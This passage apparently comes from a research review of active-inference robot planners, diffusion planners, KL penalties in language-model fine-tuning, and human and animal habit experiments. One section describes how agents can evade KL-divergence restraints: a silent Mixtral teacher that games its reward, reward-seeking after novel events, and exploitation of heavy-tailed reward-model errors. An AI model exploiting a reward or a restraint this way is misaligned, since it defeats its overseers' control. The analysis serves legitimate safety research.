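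The networks keep learning from whatever is in memory, so a long-trained robot's world model may have become worse at predicting views on the right. The robot would then keep going left because its planner could no longer find a route to the right, even if habit had little weight. Measuring the prediction error for the right-hand side of the maze just before the change would show whether the world model had deteriorated there.

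### Learning the right exit again

In a related comparison, the robots kept learning after the change. Han and colleagues measured how many steps the robots needed to reach 80% of the best possible performance. Robots with 320,000 steps of earlier training needed more steps than robots with 80,000 or 160,000.

During relearning, the habitual intention of the longest-trained robots became wider than that of the others, and their habitual ratio fell lower. They relied more on the goal-directed system but were still slower, which suggests that a persistent habit wasn't the cause. This is consistent with the first two trials, when their habit was still narrow, because it widened afterwards, as new experience stopped matching it.

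Free energy during the first 100,000 steps of relearning was also higher after longer training, which suggests that the goal-directed system needed retraining too. The complexity term may have slowed that retraining, as Han and colleagues suggest, but poor predictions of a nearly forgotten exit would also raise free energy. Either way, the result makes the model more interesting to test, because psychologists usually attribute slow change after long training mainly to the habit itself.

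### New goals in 2024

To test new goals, Han and colleagues trained 12 robots in a maze where both exits gave a reward of 1,000 points, then froze the networks. Each robot did ten trials with each type of goal, for a total of 120 trials per type. Some goals were pictures of the view from a target position, and others were to see more or less red or blue. As a baseline, the robots also acted purely from habit, which the goal could not influence.

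The main text describes the success rates as high and shows them in a bar chart without percentages, along with paths and predicted images from individual runs. In one run, the robot reached a position in the middle of the maze. This is more informative than reaching another exit because there had never been a reward there, and the robot had to follow part of a habitual route and abandon the rest.

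During training, the program had already given these robots pictures of the left and right exits at random as goals, and the mixed intention took them into account. The robots got no extra reward for going to the exit shown, since both exits gave the full reward, and no network received the goal as an input. But they had acted on such pictures thousands of times, whereas the 2023 robots had never received a goal before the test, so the earlier experiment is stronger on this point.

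Because the robots act on the goal-directed intention alone when a goal is new, the test doesn't show whether the mix can handle an unfamiliar goal. It might well handle one in this maze, where habit favours neither of two exits and should have little weight. The harder case is a robot with one strong habit and a new goal that conflicts with it. The closest test of that is the first two trials after devaluation, when the long-trained robots often failed to change.

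In their summary of the work for Microsoft Research, Han and colleagues suggest that combining reinforcement learning with active inference could improve autonomous agents in complex environments. So far they have tested the combination in small mazes with two places worth visiting, and a person or a simple rule supplied every goal. They leave how an agent would choose its own goals to future research, but suggest that it might learn or evolve a habit of doing so.

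### The missing test of the complexity term

Han and colleagues argue that the link to habit through the complexity term is crucial for planning towards new goals, but none of their maze experiments tests this directly. The 2021 work doesn't compare planning with and without the term. The 2023 work removes the term only in training, together with all randomness in the intention, and measures only habits. The main text of the 2024 work reports no test that removes the term while the robot plans. The comparison with its habit-only baseline, which removes the goal instead, shows that inferring an intention from the goal works, but not that the complexity term is the reason.

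Comparing the 2023 and 2024 robots, which had complexity weights of 100 and 0.1, cannot supply the missing evidence, because Han and colleagues changed more than the weight and the prior. They also raised the reward for an exit tenfold and, in training, raised the weight on the policy loss from 0.3 times the complexity weight to a million times it. Both robots reached their goals, so more than one setting can work if the rest of the system suits it.

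Removing the complexity term might make little difference in these mazes. The 2024 planner searches over only four numbers per intention, and the policy network has learned to avoid walls for a wide range of intentions. The 2021 planner confines every intention to values between −1 and 1, so its search could not stray far even without the term. Matsumoto and Tani's robot arm was much more sensitive to the term's weight, although they also changed the weight in training. The term should have the most effect for a body with many joints and a task where small errors matter. Han and colleagues have not yet attempted that kind of motor control.

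Their case against goal-conditioned reinforcement learning also rests on argument. They did not train such an agent in the same maze, though they could easily have given it the view from either exit as a goal. It would probably match the planner on those two goals with far less computation per movement. The picture from the middle of the maze and the colour goals would have been a better test of what the slower search adds.

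## Larger learned systems that balance a goal against learned behaviour

In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025) describe a wheeled robot at Keio University that used a goal image and learned habits to find its way around a real room. The room measured 4.7 by 6.3 metres and contained desks, stools and rows of near-identical black chairs. The researchers first steered the robot around it by remote control for 100 minutes, without aiming for any particular place, and trained two networks on the recordings. A world model learned to predict the camera images. A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, learned what the driver tended to do next. The robot received goal images only after this training.

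The diffusion policy supplies the habit prior, and exp(−G), where G is the expected free energy, replaces the goal likelihood. The robot approximates the resulting distribution by drawing eight 64-step sequences from the diffusion policy, predicting the camera images for each, and carrying out the first half of the sequence with the lowest G.

| Planner | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 75% |
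| Without the information term | 36 | 53% |
| FlowNav | 36 | 50% |
| Gaussian policy instead of the diffusion policy | 36 | 36% |
| NoMaD | 36 | 8% |
| Search without a learned prior | 9 (easier cases only) | 0% |

FlowNav and NoMaD are navigation networks that other groups trained elsewhere. Yokozawa and colleagues gave them maps of expert routes through the room but did not train them on data from that room, so their scores are weak evidence about the value of active inference.

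When the robot started facing a row of chairs that could have been in several places, it succeeded in 14 of 18 trials with the information term and 5 of 18 without it. The term made no clear difference when the starting view was distinctive (13 against 14 successes).

The search without a prior ranked 500 movement sequences per decision by the same G but never reached the goal. The Gaussian policy learned from the recordings, but unlike a diffusion policy, it has only a single peak, so it can't represent both passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right as options.

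The system still has practical limits. Each decision took about five seconds, and success fell to 37.5% in 16 trials with unfamiliar stools. Yokozawa and colleagues also set by hand how the weight on the goal rises during a trial. After a bad move, the diffusion policy sometimes proposed only ordinary driving and no way to recover, a familiar problem when reaching the goal requires behaviour outside what the system has learned.

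### Choosing from a few proposals

The Keio robot has no explicit complexity term, but drawing only eight proposals has a similar effect. Picking the best of n independent samples gives a divergence from the prior of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.20 for eight samples. It also limits rare events more tightly than a divergence penalty does. If habit leads to a collision once in 1,000 decisions, the best of eight proposals can lead to one at most eight times in 1,000. A limit of 1.20 on the divergence alone would allow about one in four.

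The same limit applies to rare but useful movements. If the diffusion policy generates a workable route once in 100 samples, a set of eight will contain one only about 8% of the time. More samples would help, but they would take longer to evaluate and allow larger departures from habit.

Search without a prior could fail because it is inefficient or because the world model predicts unfamiliar movements poorly. Neither Matsumoto and Tani's comparison with a forward model nor the Keio experiment rules out either explanation. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (Li, Jafari and Matta, 2026) ruled out the second by letting planners use an exact simulator. The task was to push a ball uphill, around an obstacle and into a goal area. With about 44 milliseconds per decision, a planner with learned proposals succeeded in 16 of 18 trials, while the cross-entropy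 method succeeded in none.

So a prior can help even when every prediction is right. However, a much longer search without a prior closed most of the gap, and the learned proposals came from successful solutions to the same task. The prior saved computation by supplying knowledge of the task that the other planner had to find by searching.

Li and colleagues also want one network to provide both the habits and the predictions. A diffusion model carrying out its own proposals succeeded in 81 of 90 simulated trials, compared with 49 for a conditional variational autoencoder. The two models predicted the ball's position almost equally accurately, so predicting well doesn't guarantee good proposals. Giving the diffusion model the wrong tilt of the board cut its success rate by 80 percentage points. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the complete loop, in which the robot infers the tilt and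 uses expected free energy to choose its actions.

### A menu of demonstrated movements

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) uses learned behaviour to restrict the planner more strictly. A person guided a robot arm through eight kinds of movement, such as lifting the lid off a pot or moving a ball from a dish to a pan. A network compressed the recordings into 64 abstract actions, each lasting about ten seconds. Given a goal image, the robot predicts the result of each action and carries out the one with the lowest expected free energy. Evaluating all 64 takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds for predicting every step.

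The menu works like a prior that gives all 64 actions equal probability and every other action zero. How often people demonstrated an action doesn't affect the choice, and the robot can't choose a movement outside the menu, however well it would suit the goal.

| System | Success in 164 trials |
|---|---|
| Full system | 70.7% |
| World model with a single timescale | 51.2% |
| Step-by-step prediction instead of the abstract world model | 37.2% |
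| Goal-conditioned diffusion policy | 24.4% |

The diffusion policy took the goal image as input and produced movements directly, so this is the kind of comparison with goal-conditioned learning that the maze experiments lacked. The gap is large, but the two systems differ in almost every respect, and Fujii and Murata did not test their planner without the menu.

In the CALVIN simulation, a standard set of manipulation tasks, the planner and the diffusion policy had similar average success rates, 37.5% and 34.8%. The planner did much better at moving a slider (44% against 2%) but never switched the light bulb, which the diffusion policy did in 53% of trials. The planner probably failed at this task because it compares whole images, and the light bulb changes only a small part of the image.

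Most failures on the real robot came from false predictions of success. For example, the robot would close its gripper on nothing because the world model predicted that the ball would still arrive in the right place. In one case, the model predicted that moving a ball out of a pot that had no ball in it would put a ball on the pan. Restricting the robot to demonstrated movements doesn't prevent this, because the robot can make a familiar movement in a situation where nobody demonstrated it.

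Fujii and Murata also had to adjust the balance between the goal and exploration by hand. With a goal precision of 100, the robot moved a visible ball towards its goal, and with a precision of 0.0001, it lifted the pot's lid to see inside. They compared only these two actions and did not test whether looking into the pot helped the robot finish a task.

*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports that active inference beat strong baselines on three long household tasks in the Habitat simulator. The system chooses among separate skills and needs no offline training. The results show that active inference can work on a modern robotics benchmark, but they don't show that learned habits are why it works.

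### Planning with diffusion models

Other researchers arrived at similar mathematics without starting from active inference. In 2022, Janner, Du and colleagues introduced Diffuser, which generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model. Training adds noise to recorded trajectories, and a network learns to remove it. To plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, while a second network guides each denoising step towards a trajectory with a better outcome.

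This push follows from the tilted prior. If τ is a trajectory, taking the logarithm turns the product of habit and goal into a sum, so the slopes add up:

slope of ln q*(τ) = slope of ln p(τ) + (1/β) × slope of ln p(goal | τ)

The diffusion model supplies the first slope, and the second network supplies the other. The result is approximate in practice because the program has to evaluate trajectories that still contain noise.

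*RA-DP* (2025) points out that this kind of guidance needs a separate network for every type of goal. The common alternative is to give the diffusion model its goals during training, but the model then handles unfamiliar goals poorly. *DynaGuide* (2025) avoids both problems in much the same way as the maze robots. It uses a separate dynamics model to predict the outcomes of a trained diffusion policy's movements, and steers the policy towards images of desired outcomes and away from images of undesired ones.

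Diffusion planners can also build new routes from pieces that resemble paths in their training data. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes CompDiffuser, which learned from paths that crossed at most four blocks of a maze. It planned routes to the opposite side of a giant maze by generating nine overlapping pieces together. This method can reach some goals even when no recorded path leads all the way there from the start, provided that each part of the route resembles the training data, but it would not give a robot a movement it had never learned.

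OGBench, the benchmark behind this test, also includes methods that learn to follow goals from recorded data. In *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), these methods are competitive on some medium-sized tasks but do much worse in large and giant mazes, where diffusion planners do better. Changing only how CompDiffuser's trained model generates its pieces improved the results wherever there was room for improvement. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) likewise compares several planners that share one trained model. The learned behaviour stays the same in these comparisons, so the gains must come from better inference.

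### Inferring a plan from a desired return

Latent-plan methods resemble the OIST robots even more closely, because they infer a hidden variable z and generate actions from it. In *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction*, Kong and colleagues (2024) learned a prior over plans, a network that turns a plan into a trajectory, and another that predicts the plan's return. To act, the program sets a desired return, samples a plan from the posterior given that return, and generates actions from the plan. The desired return plays the same role as the goal image. Using a return as the goal also exposes the method to the problem of luck when chance affects the return.

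*Generative Actor Critic* (2025) makes this scheme's prior depend on the starting state, much as the 2024 maze robot's habits depend on what it has just seen. It also keeps the part of z that predicts the return separate from the rest. *Latent Adaptive Planner for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) applies latent plans to fast robot movements learned from human demonstrations. Like GLean, it fits z to each trajectory by gradient descent. During a movement, the current belief about the plan becomes the prior for the next update, so the robot doesn't have to infer the plan from scratch whenever new observations arrive.

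| System | Learned behaviour | Evidence | How the two combine | Presented as active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokozawa and colleagues | diffusion policy | goal image, information gain | best of 8 samples | yes |
| Fujii and Murata | 64 abstract actions | goal image, information gain | best of all 64 | yes |
| *DynaGuide* | diffusion policy | desired and undesired images | push at every denoising step | no |
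| *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* | diffusion model of short paths | start and goal | overlapping pieces generated together | no |
| Kong and colleagues | prior over plans | desired return | sample from the posterior | no |

### What the benchmarks leave open

These systems show that combining a goal with a model of recorded behaviour works with camera images, on real robots and over long routes. A high score doesn't show which part of the system produced it, and sometimes the goal contributes very little.

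*LangForce* (2026) shows that a vision-language-action model, which produces robot movements from a camera image and a written instruction, can perform almost as well without the instruction. Across 24 tabletop tasks, a version trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the normal version. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually infer the task from the image alone. A fair benchmark therefore needs a baseline that acts purely from habit, and scenes in which several goals are possible.

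*APT* (2026) addresses the same weakness by splitting such a model into two factors:

p(action | image, instruction) ∝ p(action | image) × p(instruction | image, action)

The first factor is habit, which the network learns from half of the data without instructions. It then trains on all the data with instructions, so that language selects among movements the network has already learned.

The closest large-scale result to the missing test of the complexity term is Frans, Park and colleagues' *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025). They varied the guidance weight, which corresponds roughly to 1/β, on tasks with recorded data. More guidance reliably improved performance, and the method also improved policies that imitate recorded behaviour for a given goal.

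Plans worked better with a lighter complexity penalty for departing from habit. The prior is still useful, because it remains in the formula at every finite weight and excludes movements far outside the recordings. But the result is evidence against the idea that staying closer to habit generally makes a plan better.

### Language models that stay close to their starting point

Developers of language models use such penalties directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. They usually subtract from the reward β times the KL divergence of the new model from the original one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best new model is again the tilted prior, with the original model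 as the habit and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. The robots search again for every decision, whereas a language model learns the new distribution once and uses it for every answer.

Without the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original distribution, the ideal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty prevents this collapse by turning reward maximisation into inference, and they name active inference as a related framework. A commenter on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and argued that developers who want varied answers should reward variety directly.

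Later methods differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes it. *DAPO* (2025) drops it for training on long chains of reasoning, where the model has to change a great deal anyway, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly sets β to zero. Both of these papers use rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer, so the model has no learned reward model to exploit.

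*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. The penalty made the language model much better when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when the reward model was pessimistic, meaning trained to avoid overrating answers. This suggests that the penalty is useful mainly because it protects against errors in the score. For a robot, the equivalent error would be a world model wrongly predicting a match with the goal image, so a more reliable world model should reduce the need for a strong complexity term.

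### When a small divergence allows unwanted behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty may not restrain a capable agent, because the original model only imitates the people whose behaviour its designers trust. If those people would never take a certain action but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, an agent that copies the model exactly has an infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the model is zero.

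Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a rival that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the rival's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator must still give it significant weight.

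An agent can wait for the event and then act as the rival predicts. If the extra program code takes 20 bits, the resulting divergence is at most about 20 × ln 2 = 13.9, however long the agent keeps acting this way. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. It assumes an ideal imitator, and no real system reasons like one. It also assumes that the agent is capable enough to find a strategy with nearly maximal reward, and that this strategy is harmful. A sufficiently tight limit on the total divergence would still restrain the agent, but might also stop it from doing much that is useful.

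Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in Mixtral, an openly available language model. The model played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. They limited the total divergence over a conversation to 10 or 20. The teacher learned to stay silent because the student then stayed silent too, which earned a safe, neutral score. Most of the divergence came from switching to silence, and staying silent added little.

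If the original model gives a behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, making that behaviour certain requires a divergence of 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent, so the agent had probably moved further from real human behaviour than from the model. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the version with a limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports the claim that agents can exploit simple, unlikely behaviour, but it doesn't test the claim about new events.

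The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An action the demonstrators would never take gets a probability of zero, as long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

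In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that any such restraint fails once people want an AI to do what they could not do themselves, since curing malaria may require steps that no person would take. Another compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested penalising strangeness in summaries of the text as well as in individual words. A reply in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly argues that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans.

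*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a different weakness, which can arise without an ideal imitator or a new event. Suppose the original model produces a certain text once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A new model that produces this text 1% of the time gains 10 points on average while diverging from the original by only about 0.08. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the answers get no better. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, the divergence penalty works as intended. The two reward models the paper examined looked mostly light-tailed.

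This second weakness should matter less for the image planners, because no plan can score better than a perfect match with the goal. The first weakness could affect them in unfamiliar places, because their priors also only approximate the behaviour they were trained on.

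## Evidence from animals and people

Han and colleagues modelled their devaluation simulation on rat experiments that Adams and Dickinson began in the early 1980s. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing the food, or the lever may simply trigger the pressing. The outcome-devaluation test distinguishes between these possibilities. The experimenter first trains the rat to press for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter either lets the rat eat pellets until it is full or uses lithium chloride to make it nauseous after eating them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no longer receives pellets for doing so.

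The pellets are withheld in the last stage because a rat that received one could learn directly that pressing now leads to something it dislikes. Without pellets, it will press less only if it knows that the lever produces them and takes their new value into account. Adams reported in 1982 that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation but extensively trained rats do not, and Dickinson interpreted this in 1985 as a change from action to habit.

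Other animal studies show that the amount of training isn't the only factor in whether behaviour becomes habitual. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six. By contrast, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) still worked less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 sessions. An animal can also be habitual in one behaviour and flexible in another. After long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward but licked less and checked the food tray less.

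### Attempts to train habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported the human equivalent in 2009. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts to obtain such an effect. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. The other attempts used loud noise, a computer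 task with instructed changes in value, and, twice, Tricomi's procedure. De Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 people per group, compared with Tricomi's 15 or 16.

Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, repeated Tricomi's procedure and also found no effect of training length, but most of their participants kept responding for the devalued snack even after one day of training. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

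Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of those participants still wanted the food, because they could keep the snacks they earned for later. The researchers therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The share was 56% among those with one day of training and 77% among those with three, which is, if anything, the opposite of what habit theory predicts.

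The participants who changed least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. A reanalysis of Pool's and Gera's data found a similar link between liking and responding. But the correlation in the new data was only 0.32, so weak devaluation explains some of the persistence but probably not all of it. The evidence against a training effect was also modest, with a Bayes factor of 1.6 in favour of the model without one.

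Another way to test for habit is to change what the action does while keeping the reward equally attractive. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that did this, with 50, 57 and 147 people. During training, pressing a key earned a reward 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, not pressing earned a reward 90% of the time, so it was better to stop. Participants had practised one response in about four times as many blocks as the other, but they reduced both about equally. In the largest experiment, they still pressed in 40% of the available one-second intervals for the more practised response and 38% for the other. Those who kept pressing often believed that it still helped, which suggests a mistaken belief rather than a habit.

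The main positive result comes from *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which used a mobile game and found that longer training in daily life made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which is the opposite of what a model that only counts repetitions would predict.

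Stress is another proposed reason why some people appear more habitual than others. Pool and Gera reported such a link, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not reproduce it, and *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) found no such effect of acute stress.

### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits in these experiments but suppress them when they have time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes a 2019 test of this by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that two of the pictures had swapped keys. The group with more practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group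 when they had to respond quickly, but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, asked whether a deadline would also reveal habits in a devaluation test. Two groups of 29 and 28 people had the same 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to withhold responses that led to a devalued outcome, and the other had to switch some responses. Everyone responded in time with a tone, and the picture appeared 0.2 to 1.4 seconds before the tone.

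When people in the switching group had less than half a second, they were right in 89% of trials where the correct response was unchanged and 64% of trials where it had changed. With more than 1.1 seconds, this gap shrank from 25 percentage points to about 8.

The devaluation group showed no such clear pattern. Even with the least time, they correctly withheld 83% of responses for the devalued outcome, and more time did not improve this. They also failed to respond in over a fifth of the trials where they should have responded. Because withholding is the correct response for the devalued outcome, a person who runs out of time and does nothing looks goal-directed in this test. After correcting for this, Rafei and colleagues found that habitual responding fell slightly with more time, but much less than in the switching group.

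The switching results are good evidence that a practised response becomes available before people have worked out the right one. They don't show that devaluation tests would reveal the effects of over-training if people had to respond quickly. Rafei and colleagues used only one length of training, so their experiment can't measure the effect of longer training.

### Predictions of the free-energy model

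The free-energy model of Han and colleagues predicts that practice makes decisions faster and behaviour more resistant to change, because the habitual intention becomes more precise and receives more weight. These predictions agree with the classic rat experiments but fit the human evidence much less well. Decisions do get faster with practice, but almost any theory of learning predicts that.

The time-pressure results only partly fit the model. Only the robot's goal-directed intention requires a search, so habit should dominate if a deadline interrupts that search, although Han and colleagues did not simulate deadlines. But the robot also stops searching when habit is precise enough, even if it has plenty of time. This conflicts with Hardwick's results, in which long-trained participants overrode the old response when they had time. A stopping rule for people would probably have to account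 for their having just been told that the task has changed.

Most of these predictions also predate the free-energy model. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has a habitual system, which stores the values of actions, and a goal-directed system, which works out their consequences. Each system keeps track of its own uncertainty, and the more certain one controls behaviour. The goal-directed system needs less experience to become reliable, but the habitual system catches up with practice. This accounts for the effects of devaluation after short and long training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) also simulates both results with a model in which careful planning takes time. The failure to induce habits in people by over-training is therefore a problem for these models too.

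The robots of Han and colleagues differ most clearly from the older models when rewards change after long training. In the older models, the goal-directed system can recalculate as soon as it has the new values, so any delay comes mainly from habit. In the robots, the goal-directed system was itself slow to adapt.

To test this in people, researchers could give two groups different amounts of practice, change the task, and let both relearn it with unlimited time. If habit alone causes the delay, both groups should need about the same number of trials to relearn the task, as long as they use the time to plan. If the planner has become harder to retrain, the long-practised group should need more trials. Hardwick's groups performed alike when they had time, but they had already learned the new keys by then, so the test could have missed an earlier difference.

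A finding by Rafei and colleagues hints at how a planner could get worse during practice. Participants' knowledge of which picture led to which outcome fell from 93% correct on the first day to 79% before the test, and those who knew less behaved somewhat more habitually. The decline could be ordinary forgetting, because no group with less training took the same knowledge test after the same delay. The finding also illustrates a general difficulty raised by de Wit and colleagues, that failure on a devaluation test looks the same whether it comes from a strong habit or from poor goal-directed control.

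### Effort as divergence from habit

Parr, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive effort and active inference*, use the complexity term to define mental effort. Their example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the print. Most people have a habit of reading words, so naming the colour takes effort. If p(plan) is the habitual probability of a plan and G its expected free energy, the definition is

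effort = KL(q(plan) ‖ p(plan)), with q(plan) ∝ p(plan) × exp(−G(plan))

This is the tilted prior again, with a complexity weight of 1. In an invented example, the goal favours naming the colour over reading the word by 20 to 1.

| Habitual probability of naming the colour | Probability with the goal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Effort first rises as the habit of reading gets stronger, then falls, because a very strong habit leaves the plan almost unchanged. Parr and colleagues accept this, saying that such a habit prevents people from deploying effort. But someone who struggles against a strong habit and fails would usually say it took a lot of effort. The definition also works poorly for tasks such as long multiplication. If every answer is equally probable by habit, settling on one produces the same divergence whether finding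 it took a second or a minute.

Parr and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations. They could recover the strength of a simulated person's habit and motivation from that person's responses, within a certain range of values.

In *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the model to 20 people. Each person did 384 button-press Stroop trials, half "with maximum exertion" and half "as relaxed as possible". When they had to report a word's colour and the word named a different one, exertion cut the average response time from 859 to 717 milliseconds and raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.7%.

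The researchers then asked whether exertion had changed motivation, habit or both. The version of the model in which both changed had a probability of 65%, and the version in which only motivation changed had 35%. Within this model, motivation therefore almost certainly changed, but the probability that habit changed was below the 90% that Maramotti and colleagues required. This result seems plausible because people can decide to try harder but can't immediately unlearn reading.

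However, the analysis compared only versions of the same model, so it can't show that active inference explains the data better than another theory. People rated the exertion trials as more effortful (6.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale), but individual ratings did not correlate significantly with the fitted motivation or habit. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the connection between this divergence and the feeling of effort remains unproved.

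The task may not have involved a strong reading habit either. During exertion, people took almost as long to report a mismatched word (706 milliseconds) as a mismatched colour (717 milliseconds). Reading might have had more of an advantage if people had said their answers aloud instead of pressing buttons.

### The cost of complicated policies

Another group of studies measures departure from a default in tasks where people or animals learn which action suits which situation. Here the default is how often the agent takes each action overall. A policy that responds differently in every situation is complex, while one that always takes the same action has a complexity of zero. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (2024) gives the cost of action a in situation s as

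ln P(a | s) − ln P(a)

The average of this cost is the policy's complexity. It equals the average KL divergence between the action probabilities in each situation and the overall action probabilities. If Q is the average reward for an action, the best policy under a limit on complexity is

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

where β is the complexity weight. This is the form that the planners use, but the default depends on the policy itself. For example, suppose that "left" is correct in 90% of trials and "right" in 10%. A policy that is always correct has a cost of 0.11 in the common trials and 2.30 in the rare ones, and so an average complexity of 0.33. An agent with a lower limit should therefore make most of its mistakes by going left when it should go right.

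Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found this kind of bias in people across several tasks. Participants favoured actions they took often overall, and so ignored some information about the present situation. They did this more when the same action was best in several situations, and when they had more to remember. The effect of memory load is evidence linking the bias to a limited resource, as theories of bounded rationality propose. A simple tendency to repeat actions wouldn't by itself explain this effect.

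The dopamine study fitted the same formula to mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. Correct responses earned different amounts of reward on the two sides. The study links greater policy complexity to smaller dopamine responses, which suggests that something in the brain corresponds to this complexity. But the measured complexity is a property of the mouse's policy, and the formula doesn't specify how the brain computes it.

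A policy that depends on the situation can still be habitual. Someone who always brakes at red lights and drives on at green ones has a complex policy by this measure, though both responses may be habits. In Han and colleagues' 2024 robot, the prior can depend on what the robot sees, so following such a habit isn't penalised. Lai and Gershman's results support a preference for simple policies, which is related to the robot's complexity term but different from it.

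### Fitting a habit prior to choices and reaction times

*Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* (2024) extends the habit model of Schwöbel and colleagues, in which the prior is based on counts of past actions. The simulated agent repeatedly samples plans from the posterior and stops when it is confident enough. The number of samples determines its reaction time, so a strong habit that agrees with the goal leads to faster decisions. The model reproduces the skewed distribution typical of human reaction times and known patterns from two standard laboratory tasks. The simulations match published findings only qualitatively, so they show that the model can produce such behaviour, but not how well it predicts a particular person's behaviour.

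Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, fitted related models to data from 60 people. Participants saw a target in one of four places and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating 12-step sequence, which people learned mostly without noticing. In 15% of trials, participants could choose between two targets, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance. The learned sequence sometimes led to the better target and sometimes to the worse one.

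People chose the better target in about 85% of these trials overall, more often when the sequence led to it and less often when it led to the other. They were also about 17 milliseconds faster when sequence and reward agreed. To explain the choices, Wagner and colleagues calculated how often a person had pressed each key after the same two preceding presses. The simplest of their habit models is

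log-odds of the better target = θ_Q × difference in learned reward + θ_R × difference in habitual frequency

with θ_Q and θ_R fitted to each person. On a measure of predictive fit where lower is better, models with this count of repetitions averaged 43,330 and models without it 44,306. This is strong evidence that people's own history of repetition influenced their choices, beyond what the rewards and the type of trial explain.

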